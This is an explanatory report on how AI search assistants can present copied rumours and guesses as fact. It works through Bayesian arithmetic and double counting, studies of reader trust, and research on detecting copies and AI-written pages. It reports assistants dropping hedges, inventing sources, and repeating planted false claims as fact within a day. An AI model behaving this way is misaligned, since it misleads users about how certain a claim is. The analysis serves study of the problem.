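# How AI assistants that search the web can turn shared speculation into apparent fact

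## How a searching assistant writes an answer, and where speculation could become fact

A retrieval-augmented assistant is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) that fetches documents, mostly web pages, and writes its answer from them. ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity work this way when they search, and so do Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above the ordinary search results. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) compared Google's responses to the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025. Over that year, AI Overviews spread from 7 countries to 229, and the share of US queries that got an AI answer rose from 42% to 67%.

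A searching assistant gives the reader one written answer instead of a list of sources. The reader usually can't tell from that answer, as someone scanning ten links could, that six of the sources are the same story or that one comes from the company concerned. If the sources are guesses that repeat each other, their agreement can look like confirmation. The answer can also drop words like "may" and "reportedly", and so present as fact a claim that nobody was in a position to assert.

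### From question to answer

The assistant first decides whether to search. According to *Web search tool*, Anthropic's documentation for the search function of its Claude models, Claude searches when a question depends on recent or changing information and answers from its training when it draws on stable knowledge.

An assistant that searches rarely uses the question as typed. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8. ChatGPT might send a search provider "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", look at the results, and then send something more specific. In its guide for website owners, Google calls sending several related queries at once "query fan-out".

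Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, measured these steps by replaying 651 questions about US home internet through two small models, GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, up to October 2026. GPT-5.4 nano wrote about four queries per question. It added a brand the user had not mentioned to 28% of them, and it often searched again for vendors from the first round. Chen and Koudas did not test rumours, but if a model searches for them the same way, one early page with a date in it could prompt a second search for that date, which would find more pages that include it.

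The search system then ranks what it finds. In the replay, closeness in meaning to the queries predicted the ranking better than shared words did, though neither explained much of the order. Many systems also cut pages into passages and rank those. *SAGEO Arena* (2026) describes a research version of the full pipeline, in which a second model re-ranks the retrieved passages by scoring each one against the query independently of the others. Scoring passages this way cannot detect that two of them repeat the same rumour in different words, though a commercial engine may catch duplicates at another step.

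The top passages go into the model's context window, the text it can read while it writes. In the basic version of Anthropic's search tool, every result goes in. In newer versions, Claude first writes code to keep only the relevant results. But filtering for relevance does little to keep out speculation, because nine copies of a rumour about the user's topic are all relevant.

The model then writes the answer, following instructions. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) includes a template that researchers use for this step. It specifies an accurate and concise answer in an expert's voice, with an "unbiased and journalistic tone" and a citation immediately after every sentence. It has no instruction to report how sure the sources were or to check whether they copied each other. Commercial products have their own instructions, which may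 be better.

The citations show the reader only a small part of what the model read. GPT-5.4 nano consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited 3, mostly from the top of its list. It cited 43.8% of the pages ranked first and 3.5% of those ranked eleventh to twentieth. Three links give the reader little idea whether the other 23 pages were separate pieces of work. The links are also unlikely to lead to where a rumour began, since Chen and Koudas found that, at the same rank, Reddit threads had 0.3 times the odds of being cited that other pages had. A citation from Claude includes up to 150 characters of the source's text, which is enough for one sentence but often too short to include a caveat from two sentences earlier.

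### An invented example

In this invented example, a user asks an assistant when an unreleased phone will launch. The assistant finds twelve pages. Nine trace back to one forum post whose writer thought March was likely. Two others give March as a guess based on the maker's past launch dates. One quotes the maker, which has not set a date. The assistant answers, "It launches in March."

Each of the twelve pages is a *report*, a single page or article that states a claim. The forum post is an *origin*, the first report or observation from which a group of reports descends. The nine pages that descend from it are *copies*, which derive from an earlier report, word for word or reworded, and add no new evidence. *Speculation* is a claim someone makes without evidence that would settle it, whether or not they say so. All eleven March pages are speculation, including any that sound certain.

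Two reports are *independent* if, given the truth, an error in one doesn't change the chance of an error in the other. The nine copies are far from independent, because if the forum poster was wrong, they are all wrong. The two pages that reason from past launches are independent of the forum post, unless the poster also relied on past launches, but they both use the same history. So the eleven pages have at most two independent sources.

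*Corroboration* is the support a further report adds because it is at least partly independent of earlier ones. *Double counting* is treating reports with a shared origin as if they were independent. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, call it a long-standing failure in information fusion, the field concerned with combining readings from several sensors or sources. Language models now combine sources in a similar way when they answer from retrieved texts, and several of those texts often derive from one source. Probability theory is needed to work out how much support a partly independent report should add.

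*Source credibility* is how much a source should be believed on a particular subject. A product's maker, for example, is more credible about its launch date than a forum is. A *hedge* is a word or phrase that marks a claim as less than certain. *Expressed certainty* is how sure a text sounds, and *certainty inflation* happens when a text sounds surer than the source it was written from. *Warranted confidence* is how probable a claim is when the evidence is weighed correctly.

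The phone may well launch in March, but the assistant still claimed more than anyone knew. Its answers should be *calibrated*, meaning that its stated confidence should match how often such statements prove true. If it stated a hundred launch dates as fact on evidence like this and sixty proved correct, it would be right more often than not but still badly calibrated.

### The argument in five premises

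The worry can be set out as an argument:

1. Many of the retrieved pages share few origins.
2. The model treats the number of agreeing pages as support.
3. The model does not correct enough for how well informed the sources are.
4. The model drops the sources' hedges when it writes.
5. The reader believes the answer at the confidence it expresses.

Therefore the reader becomes more confident of a guess than the evidence warrants.

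All five are empirical claims, and any of them could fail for a given model or question. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) provides some support for the first two. It matched 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles from 2017–2019 to a near-copy at another outlet. It also found that Llama 3.2 3B accepted 6% of false claims about invented people when given one report, and 71% when given three identical reports. A model's tendency to favour a claim because it appears more often in the preceding text is called *repetition bias*. Llama 3.2 3B is a small model, though, and the rise was not significant for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

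In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) had experts review answers about the European Union that Google's Gemini models had written from open web search. The experts flagged at least one cited source in 35% of the reviewed answers, almost always as untrustworthy or irrelevant, even though the prompt had explicitly steered the model towards authoritative sources and away from blogs.

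The conclusion does not need all five, because a guess can become an apparent fact without shared origins or any counting of pages. Suppose the assistant found only the forum post. If it believed the post, left out the poster's "likely" and passed the date on, it would mislead the user just the same. In the test by Metales and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% of the false claims about invented people based on a single report.

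Those two premises make the problem worse only in combination. Copies do no harm if the assistant ignores how many pages make a claim, and counting pages is sensible when the pages are independent. But when an assistant counts copies, a guess can outweigh a better page, by eleven to one in the phone example.

The argument depends on the other three premises. An assistant that fully accounted for what its sources knew would trust the maker's page, or recognise that nobody knew if the search found no such page. If the assistant kept the hedges, the user would read, correctly, that rumours point to March. And a reader who discounted the answer enough would not be harmed by it.

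The premise about hedges is too narrow, because a hedge may disappear before the assistant reads the source. For example, a forum's "I'd guess March" becomes a blog's "tipped for March" and then a headline about the March launch. An assistant that matched the headline's tone would not have dropped a hedge. The argument requires only that the answer sound surer than the evidence warrants, and dropping hedges is one way that can happen.

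Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) lists "corroborating web results" among its safeguards and says AI Overviews are designed to show only information that high-quality results support. By that standard, a statement is corroborated if a good page backs it, even if the page has no evidence of its own. Google concedes that responses in AI Mode, its more conversational search, may reflect an imbalance when the vast majority of information on a topic represents one view. It also tries to keep AI Overviews from appearing in "data voids", searches for which little high-quality information exists. The launch date of an unannounced phone seems to be a clear example of a data void, but only tests of the real products can show whether the safeguard takes effect in such cases.

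### Whether readers believe what they read

The fifth premise is about people, and here the experiments point in a fairly consistent direction without quite supporting the premise as worded.

*Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some users of Microsoft's Copilot thought its answers gave whatever occurred most often across all its sources. One was sure that in "everything that is written about honey, this is a common point". A reader who believes this will take an unqualified answer as a sign of wide agreement, but copies of a single claim can make agreement look wider than it is.

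Few readers check the sources behind an answer. Aral and colleagues cite a Pew analysis from July 2025 in which US users clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when an AI summary appeared, compared with 15% when none did. The links seem to reassure people whether or not they follow them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues showed participants chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, some of them random. Citations raised trust even when they were random, but trust was lower among participants who checked them. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) describes a larger experiment with both valid and broken references. According to Aral and colleagues, it found that references raised trust even when they were wrong or made up.

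Hedges change what people accept, so dropping or misplacing one can mislead readers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment in which people worked with an AI partner. Hedging only the partner's wrong statements cut acceptance of those statements from 59% to 34%. When hedges were placed according to the partner's own uncertainty, 13 of the 42 were on correct statements, which participants then rated as less likely to be right.

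*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) complicates the premise. In the study, 304 US participants rated claims on a slider, read an AI response and rated the claims again. The responses varied in detail and confidence. Detailed responses at medium confidence produced the largest overall changes in belief, although the researchers had predicted that more confident responses would have a larger effect. Highly confident responses also shifted beliefs but persuaded fewer people to switch sides.

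That is evidence that readers' belief doesn't rise in simple proportion to how sure an answer sounds. But the medium-confidence responses had no hedges and no "undoubtedly"; they simply stated the claim, with sources. "It launches in March" is worded the same way. Wu and colleagues also noticed that the model they used to write the responses left out words like "might" unless told to include them. One limit is that the AI was always right in the fact-checking half of the study, so the experiment measured persuasion rather than deception.

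This evidence better supports the more modest premise that plain, cited answers make many readers more likely to believe the claims in them, and that few readers check. That premise is enough to support the conclusion.

### Invention, miscitation and planted pages

Three other faults can produce the same sentence about the phone, and people often lump them together with this one.

An assistant can invent the date without any source. Aral and colleagues report that Perplexity and another AI search engine, Arc, confidently described "Jevin's theory of social echoes", which does not exist, and supplied fake references. Searching doesn't rule this out, because a model can still write from memory. Chen and Koudas found that in 46% of the cases where ChatGPT (running GPT-5.4 nano) named a brand the question hadn't mentioned, no cited page named it. Such invention is usually called hallucination,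 but some writers use the word more broadly. A. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, applies it to an AI Overview that presented an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. That answer had a source, but the assistant misjudged what kind of page it was, which is much closer to what happens with speculation.

The assistant can also cite a page that doesn't support the sentence it is attached to, as *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) notes. If the link after "It launches in March" led to a page about last year's model, that would be miscitation, and a reader who clicked would catch it. OpenAI advises users to open a cited source and check that it supports the answer. The claim about the invented phone could easily pass that check, because all nine copies mention March, and if the writer of the cited copy had already dropped the forum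 poster's hedge, nothing on the page would look wrong.

Finally, somebody may have planted the claim. Einarsson and colleagues mention a journalist who put a made-up claim on a personal page and watched mainstream assistants repeat it as fact within a day. Planting exploits some of the same weaknesses, but it has a culprit, whom a search company can go after with spam rules. Honest speculation can come to look like fact without anyone lying. The forum poster said what they thought, the bloggers passed on a rumour that really was going round, and the two writers who looked up past launch dates made reasonable guesses.

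## When agreement between sources is evidence

If three witnesses who have never spoken to each other give the police the same number plate, the police have good reason to believe it. But if two of them only heard it from the third, the police have just one witness. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, can be used to calculate how much this difference matters.

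### Independent reports

The rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.5 means odds of 1, and 0.8 means odds of 4. Each new report multiplies the odds by its *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of getting that report if the claim is true divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false.

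Suppose a yes-or-no claim starts at even odds, and each source is right 65% of the time whether the claim is true or false. A source will then report the claim as true with probability 0.65 if it is true and 0.35 if it is false. Each independent report that the claim is true multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, 0.65/0.35, or about 1.857. One report raises the odds from 1 to 1.857, a probability of 0.65. A second raises them to 3.45 (0.775), and a third to 6.40 (0.865). Ten such reports would raise the probability to 0.998, even though each source is wrong 35% of the time.

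Multiplying the same ratio again and again is only valid if the reports are independent. In general, the ratio for a second report has to take the first one into account:

P(second report | claim true, first report) / P(second report | claim false, first report)

If the reports are independent, the first report doesn't change either probability, so the ratio is 1.857 again. If the second source always copies the first, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

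The Condorcet jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes, also depends on independence. If every juror has the same chance of being right, above one half, and they err independently, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the jury grows. When each juror is right 65% of the time, the majority is right 72% of the time with three jurors, 85% with eleven and over 99% with a hundred and one. In 2004, Dietrich and List changed one assumption by having all the jurors base their votes on the same body of evidence, as Bara (2026) recounts in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*. The guarantee can then fail. If the evidence is misleading, even the most competent jurors can be wrong, and adding more of them doesn't help.

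### Reports that share a source

Most reports that share a source fall somewhere between full independence and perfect copying. Shao and colleagues model these cases. A source judges whether a claim is true or false and is right with probability *a*. Several reports then pass on the source's view, but each one independently reverses it with probability *e*. Shao and colleagues keep the reliability of a single report at 0.65 and vary the *dependence*, the correlation between whether one report is right and whether another is. At a dependence of 0, the reports' errors are independent, and at 1, the reports are pure copies.

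At a dependence of 0.3, *a* is 0.749 and *e* is 0.199. Suppose three reports from the source all give the claim as true. If it is true, there are two ways this could happen:

- The source was right and no report reversed it: 0.749 × 0.801³ = 0.385.
- The source was wrong and all three reports reversed it: 0.251 × 0.199³ = 0.002.

If the claim is true, the probability that all three reports support it is 0.387. If the claim is false, they all support it only if the source was wrong and no report reversed it (0.251 × 0.801³ = 0.129), or the source was right and all three reports reversed it (0.749 × 0.199³ = 0.006), for a total probability of 0.135. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 2.868. Starting from even odds, the probability that the claim is true is 2.868/3.868, or 0.741.

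The same working for the other levels gives:

| Dependence | Chance the source is right (*a*) | Chance a report reverses it (*e*) | Value of three agreeing reports, in independent reports | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.350 | 3 | 0.865 |
| 0.3 | 0.749 | 0.199 | 1.702 | 0.741 |
| 0.6 | 0.688 | 0.101 | 1.274 | 0.688 |
| 1 | 0.650 | 0.000 | 1 | 0.650 |

The fourth column is the power to which 1.857 must be raised to get the likelihood ratio. At a dependence of 0.3, the second agreeing report is worth about half an independent one (0.527), and the third is worth less than a fifth of one (0.176). At 0.6, the third is worth almost nothing (0.031).

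More reports make it clearer what the source thinks, but they can't make anyone surer of the claim than of the source. At a dependence of 0.3, a million agreeing reports would give 0.749, barely more than three do. The model also shows that counting every source once is a mistake in the other direction, since it would give 0.650 where the right answer is 0.741. And if two of the three reports agree and the third contradicts them, together they are worth exactly one report at any dependence below 1. (When their prompts stated all the parameters, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came very close to the correct weights in October 2026, while two smaller models did not.)

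For numerical estimates there is an older and simpler formula. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied sources whose errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If the errors are equally spread and every pair has correlation ρ, then *k* sources are worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With ρ at 0.3, three sources are worth 1.875 and nine are worth 2.65. However many there are, they can never be worth more than 1/ρ, which is 3.33 here. At 0.6 the ceiling is 1.67. Bara shows where the ceiling comes from when the reports share one source: ρ is then the part of each report's error variance that comes from the source. Averaging many reports cancels the mistakes the reporters made on their own, but the source's mistake is in all of them.

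Treating reports that share a source as independent can create false confidence. In an experiment by Bara, a small "Haiku-class" language model estimated a fictional company's revenue from a short memo, up to 32 times per memo. A formula then pooled the estimates as if they were independent and gave a range that should have contained the true revenue 95% of the time. The range contained it 94% of the time with one estimate, but only 26% of the time with 32 estimates from the same memo. When 16 estimates came from 16 separate memos, the figure was 93%, so the number of estimates alone didn't cause the drop.

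You often can't tell from the text of reports whether they are independent. Suppose two sources, each right 70% of the time, both report that a claim is true. The claim has a probability of 0.70 if one copied the other, and 0.845 if they worked independently. Bara proves that a rule that uses only the reports must be off by at least 0.072 in one of the two cases, because the reports are identical in both. An assistant would need some clue about where the pages came from, such as a link or a named source. Similar wording is an unreliable clue, because people who copy can reword, and independent witnesses of the same event can use the same words.

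### Guesses that carry no information

The sources so far have all had some relevant information. Suppose instead that a gossip site predicts a March launch for every new phone. It would publish the same prediction whether or not the launch was in March, so its likelihood ratio is 1. Agreement among a hundred such sites leaves the odds unchanged, so it isn't evidence of a March launch, even if the prediction turns out to be right.

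Most speculators reason from some evidence, but often from the same public facts, so they tend to agree even without copying each other. Barnett gives an example in *Belief Dependence*. Dawn tells the sex of a chicken from its head movements, and millions of other people tell it from its strut. Both methods are 90% reliable, and nobody ever misapplies them. Dawn judges a passing chicken female, and the millions judge it male. An onlooker who knows all this should be undecided, because the millions have all applied the same method to the same chicken. Barnett proposes more generally that when people's agreement was certain in advance, their shared belief is worth only as much as one person's.

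Writers who guess a launch date from past launches are all relying on the same evidence. The first guess is useful to a reader who doesn't know the past dates, because it roughly summarizes them, but a second adds little or nothing. A reader who already knows the dates learns nothing from either guess unless the writer has noticed something in them that the reader missed.

A launch date also differs from a yes-or-no claim in having many possible answers. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) gives a formula for an ideal reasoner in which the weight of a report depends on how often a mistaken source would give the same answer. Suppose a source names the right month half the time. If its mistakes are spread evenly over the other eleven months, it will rarely name March by mistake, so a report of March favours March over any other given month by 11 to 1. But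 if every mistaken source says March, because last year's phone came out in March, the ratio falls to 1. Two strangers who independently name the same date are therefore convincing if the date is an odd one, but not if it is the obvious guess.

### The phone example in numbers

In the previous section's invented example, eleven pages gave March as the phone's release date, and one quoted the maker, which had not set a date. The likelihood ratios here are also invented.

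Suppose the maker's past launches would lead a careful reader to give March a 40% chance, or odds of 2 to 3. The two pages that base their predictions on those launches add nothing, because the 40% already accounts for them. The forum poster might have heard something from inside the company, so suppose the post is 1.5 times as likely to appear if the launch really is in March. Nine pages repeat the post, but it is still one piece of evidence, so it multiplies the odds by 1.5 only once, which makes them even. The maker would be a little less likely to say it had no date if it had already planned a March launch, so its page multiplies the odds by 0.8. The final odds are 4 to 5, a probability of 44%.

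An assistant that treated the eleven March pages as independent would multiply the odds by 1.5 eleven times, a factor of about 86. With the same starting point and the same allowance for the maker's page, it would reach 98%. The gap doesn't depend much on using 1.5. With a ratio of 1.3, the careful reader ends at 41%, and an assistant that counts all eleven pages separately ends at 91%. If the forum poster was also just going by past launches, the correct figure is 35%, slightly lower than before the search.

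### What repetition can add

Copies are arguably stronger evidence than this, because editors choose what to repeat. If they are even slightly more likely to repeat a true claim than a false one, each copy has a likelihood ratio above 1 after accounting for the original.

Barnett sets out the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's example of a student called Chad who copies Beth's answer in a logic exam. If Chad checked the answer first, his agreement is clearly some evidence that it is right. If he checked only that Beth was good at logic, an onlooker still learns something about Beth. If he would have copied whatever she wrote, his agreement adds no evidence. In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2006) likewise rejects the general principle that opinions add nothing unless they are independent, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman relies on. Coady thinks this matters for how people should treat rumours.

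This is right as a point about probability, but how much it matters in a web search is a separate question. Suppose a blog would repeat the March rumour with probability 0.6 if it were true and 0.5 if it were false. Each repetition then multiplies the odds that the rumour is true by 1.2. Nine blogs that each decided independently whether to repeat it would multiply the odds by 5.2, raising an even chance to 84%.

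But blogs that ignored the rumour are evidence as well. Each has a ratio of 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, so six silent blogs bring the factor of 5.2 down to about 1.35, and eight bring it below 1. A search for the rumour mostly returns pages that mention it, so the results show an assistant the nine blogs but not how many others ignored it. The editors also probably didn't choose independently. They all judged the same post by whether it sounded plausible, so a plausible but false post would have fooled most of them. An editor with no contact at the maker also has very little to check an unannounced date against, so a ratio of 1.2 for each blog that repeated the rumour seems too high for this kind of claim.

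Repetition could also help by provoking denials. If the maker would deny a wrong date 40% of the time and a right one 10% of the time, silence is 1.5 times as likely when the date is right (0.9/0.6). That silence is evidence for the date, but it counts only once, however many pages repeat the rumour. It may be somewhat stronger evidence after nine articles than after one, because wider coverage makes it more likely that the maker has seen the rumour and had a reason to respond. If the company never comments on rumours, its silence isn't evidence either way.

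Copies of a claim can carry some weight as evidence when the people who repeated it were able to check it, or when someone who knew the truth had reason to correct errors but did not object. Even then, nine copies don't count as nine independent reports.

### People double count too

Economists call the human version of this mistake *correlation neglect*. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested it by asking participants to estimate a hidden number. Four computers each drew a noisy signal of the number. One group saw all four signals. Another group saw the first signal and three reports, each averaging the first signal with one of the others. This group had enough information to work out the original signals.

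One task from a variant of the experiment shows how overlapping reports can mislead people. One group saw the signals 810, −822, −99 and 409, which average 74.5. The second group saw 810 and its average with each of the other signals: −6, 355.5 and 609.5. Simply averaging these four numbers gives 442.25, which is too high because 810 contributes to all of them. The median answer was 75 in the first group and 208.5 in the second.

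Enke and Zimmermann scored answers from 0, for fully correcting for the overlap, to 1, for ignoring it. In the main experiment, with 47 people in each group, the median was 0.68 with overlapping reports and 0.05 without. Tripling the payment for accuracy hardly changed the medians (0.65 and 0.02), and people didn't improve over the ten rounds. But in a simpler version of the task, the median fell to 0. Enke and Zimmermann conclude that most participants could do the arithmetic but approached the problem the wrong way, and that directing their attention to the overlap had a large effect.

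*The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) used material closer to a page of search results than the numbers in the earlier study. It reports five online experiments with 240 US adults each. In the first, people read made-up news articles about Japan's economy. Two groups read four optimistic articles and one pessimistic one. The optimistic articles cited four different experts for one group and the same expert for the other. A third group read only one article on each side. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how strongly they agreed that the economy would keep improving.

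Citing four experts raised agreement by 15 points over the group that read one article on each side, and citing one expert four times raised it by 13. Participants generally remembered whom the articles had cited, so they hadn't missed the repetition. The results were similar when student essays replaced the news articles (12 and 11 points) and when people had to identify the sources before giving their rating (14 and 11).

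They may not have been wrong. If four journalists all go to one economist, that may be evidence that the economist is worth listening to, which is the same argument as the one about editors. Yousif and colleagues used student essays to make this explanation less likely, but they accept that participants could still have assumed the students picked credible sources. In another of the experiments, half the participants said beforehand that articles with separate sources were more believable. Among them, the repeated source still raised agreement by 14 points, compared with 20 for separate sources. The researchers treat the two as equal because the difference wasn't statistically significant. But with about 40 people in each group, the test could easily have missed a real tendency to give the repeated source somewhat less weight.

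Participants may also have doubted that the experts presented as separate were really independent, since economists often use the same data. UNSW's *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* (2022) describes a study by Saoirse Connor Desai and colleagues that replicated the original result and set out to test this explanation. If this explanation is correct, some participants in the earlier experiments gave too little weight to independent sources, as well as too much to sources that repeated each other.

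The effect mostly disappeared when the claim was about a bear on a school campus. Belief rose by 23 points when several students each reported the bear, but by only 4 when the articles all relied on one student. People seem to understand that reports of a sighting depend on who saw it. They are less careful about sources when the claim is a forecast or a judgement, as most speculation is.

*How Convincing Is a Crowd?* tested 78 US adults on 60 real-world claims each, using mock social media posts. Almost all participants moved towards the consensus, and most did not distinguish between people who had reached it independently and people who had used the same sources. Some gave more weight to the independent consensus.

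## How many origins stand behind the pages a search returns

The argument's first premise is that many of the pages an assistant retrieves come from a few original sources. The best evidence comes from news, because outlets routinely reuse each other's material and researchers can compare whole articles automatically. Researchers know much less about forums, rumour sites and shopping guides, where a lot of speculation appears.

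### Copying between news outlets

Metales and colleagues drew their random sample of 200,000 English articles from 6,877 outlets and looked for text that more than one outlet had published. Checking every pair would have taken 20 billion comparisons, so they used a standard shortcut. They cut the first 2,000 characters of each article into *shingles*, overlapping runs of five words. "The phone will launch in March" contains two: "the phone will launch in" and "phone will launch in March". The similarity of two articles is the number of shingles they share divided by the number of different shingles across the two. Identical texts score 1, and unrelated texts score close to 0.

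A method called MinHash estimates this score without comparing the full lists. It puts all shingles in a random order and finds which of an article's shingles comes first. The chance that two articles have the same first shingle equals their similarity. Metales and colleagues repeated this with 64 random orders and took the share of matches as the estimate. They linked two articles from different outlets if the estimate was at least 0.6, then joined the linked pairs into chains.

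This linked 37,705 articles (18.9%) to a near-copy at another outlet. They formed 12,243 chains, of which 7,550 involved two outlets, 3,858 involved three to five, 670 involved six to ten, and 165 involved more than ten.

The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection it came from. If an article had one copy in the collection, the sample had a 28% chance of including that copy, and if it had nine, the chance of including at least one was 95%. So the method would have caught most widely copied stories but missed most articles with a single copy.

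Metales and colleagues also labelled 150 of the linked pairs by how the two articles were related:

| Relation | What the two outlets had in common | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Wire copy | A story from a news agency such as Reuters or AP | 52 |
| Same owner | An article shared within one media group | 40 |
| Syndication | Other licensed material, such as columns | 22 |
| Press release | The same release or statement | 8 |
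| Aggregator | One outlet's article, republished by the other | 1 |
| False match | Only standard text, such as a login page | 27 |

An AI assistant drafted these labels. Two of the researchers then labelled 100 pairs without seeing the drafts and agreed every time on whether one article really depended on the other or on a shared source. The false matches don't seem to inflate the main figure. When the researchers deleted lines that recurred across many articles, 97% of the labelled pairs that remained were real, and the share of linked articles was still 18.9%.

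If each chain counts as one text, the 200,000 articles contain about 174,500 different texts. That figure covers every subject in the news for three years, but someone who searches for one story gets articles about that story. If the story came from an agency, much of the first page could be a single chain.

### Why rewording hides a copy

Matching shingles works badly on reworded text, because each changed word can alter five shingles. If a writer replaced one word in ten at random, about 59% of the shingles would stay the same (0.9⁵), and the similarity would fall to about 0.42, well below the threshold.

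Metales and colleagues tested this by making two versions of each of 200 articles. One was a reprint with the credit, the first line and the last 30% removed, the way newspapers cut agency stories. The other was a rewrite by phi4, a small open model instructed to keep every fact, name and number. The detector linked 92% of the reprints to the original, but none of the rewrites. It also missed every rewrite by Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

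The researchers then tried a test that can detect copies even after they have been reworded. Reporters who look into an event themselves usually find something new, such as another witness or another figure, while a rewrite mostly keeps the original's names and numbers. The *entity-novelty test* measures what share of the names, dates, amounts and quotations in the later article is missing from the earlier one. If the share is below 40%, the test treats the later article as a copy. It caught 91% of phi4's rewrites, 90% of Gemini's and 81% of Llama's, and wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 independent reports. When phi4 was told to add invented details, the test still caught 74% of its rewrites.

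The entity novelty test did much worse with articles by journalists. In 63 pairs, two outlets had used the same source, such as an agency story or a press release, but published largely different text. The test identified only 17% of these pairs as sharing a source, because journalists usually add names and figures of their own. Those additions often have nothing to do with the claim in question. An article that repeats a launch rumour and adds last year's sales figures counts as new under the test, even though it has no new evidence about the launch. None of the other measures tested separated such pairs well from independent reports, although plain word overlap did better than entity novelty because some journalists keep long passages from the source.

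These pairs also give a rough idea of how much copying a text matcher misses. They came from a set of 250 pairs in which two outlets seemed to have covered the same event within a day, in mostly different words. The two researchers who labelled the set agreed that 100 pairs were independent reports of the same event and that 63 shared a source. So nearly four in ten of those 163 pairs shared a source that the shingle method could not have found. The proportion may not hold for news in general, because the researchers had picked pairs with similar titles and several names in common.

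### Shared origins in search answers

An archive of news articles can show how much copying there is, but not how much of it gets into an assistant's answers. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) has the closest measurement of that. It examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent, and looked for the "evidence roots" behind the cited pages, which are roughly what this report calls origins. In 33.2% of the answers, several cited pages traced back to the same root.

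The rate is a little higher among answers that seemed corroborated. In 27 of the 256 answers, the main claim had no valid citation or only one supporting source. Of the other 229, 85 (37%) had no second independent root.

All 256 answers had passed Tencent's check against a known correct answer, so sharing a root had not made any of them wrong. Answers about rumours can't be checked this way, because no correct answer exists yet. Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for speculation, whether for rumours, forecasts or unannounced launch dates. There also seems to be no such figure for forums or for affiliate pages, which earn a commission when readers buy the products they recommend.

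Rumours might be expected to share origins more often than ordinary news does. A public event can have hundreds of witnesses, but only a few people know an unannounced launch date, so a genuine leak could start in only a few places. A rumour also fits in one sentence, which is easy to reword. But anyone can make a guess. A question such as who will win an election may attract hundreds of forecasts made without copying. These would count as separate origins, and a copy detector would not flag them, even though most might rest on the same few polls.

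### Web pages that cite each other

A claim can also collect sources even though nobody observed what it describes. Lily Ray works in search engine optimisation (SEO), the business of getting web pages to rank higher. In *The AI Slop Loop*, Ray (2026) describes asking Perplexity in 2025 for the latest SEO news. The answer described a "September 2025 'Perspective' Core Algorithm Update" that Google had supposedly just released, with an emphasis on "deeper expertise".

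There had been no such update. Ray was immediately suspicious, partly because Google had not named its core updates in years. Perplexity cited two pages, both posts on SEO agencies' blogs that Ray judged to be AI-generated. The story had spread to several websites, and months later ChatGPT and Google's AI search features were still explaining how the update had changed rankings.

Ray's working theory is that a model invented the update while writing one article, automated sites copied it, and other sites copied those. This is plausible, but Ray does not identify the first page. If a writer then asks an assistant about the update and publishes the answer, the next assistant finds one more page that confirms it. A reader who followed the citations would find a source at every step but might never reach anyone who had seen an announcement from Google.

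In January 2026, Ray published a made-up Google update on a personal blog, so the claim's origin is certain. The post said Google had approved the update "between slices of leftover pizza". No other site made the claim, but AI Overviews repeated it within 24 hours. Ray later deleted the post because other sites had started to cover it and people were seeing it in their news feeds.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in August 2026 about 24% of the web pages open to crawlers contained text that AI had written or edited. The share ranged from 11.6% on the best-connected domains to 27.5% on the least connected, such as those of small businesses and hobbyists. If search engines favour well-connected sites, their results might contain less AI text than the web as a whole.

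*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) found little sign of such a filter in Bing. The researchers ran 10,000 how-to searches in 2025 and looked for sites made up mostly of machine-written text. These made up 13.6% of the sites they could classify, and at least one appeared in the top ten for 43.8% of searches. The machine-written sites ranked barely lower than the others. Both percentages are probably too low because the detector is less reliable on text from newer models. It missed all 67 test sites the researchers built with an updated website builder in September 2026.

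Figures for Google come mainly from SEO firms. Search Engine Journal reports data from one such firm, Ahrefs, on about 150,000 pages from Google's top ten in June 2026. On average, Ahrefs' detector classed 27.1% of the text on first-ranked pages as AI-generated, and 30.9% on tenth-ranked pages. Graphite, which counted whole articles instead, put the AI-generated share in Google Search at 12% in May 2024, and UTS (2026) reports 14% from a follow-up.

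AI assistants also cite AI-generated pages. In *Synthetic Sources*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four assistants. Among the cited pages whose text they could extract, their detector classified about 16% as AI-generated. The rate was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

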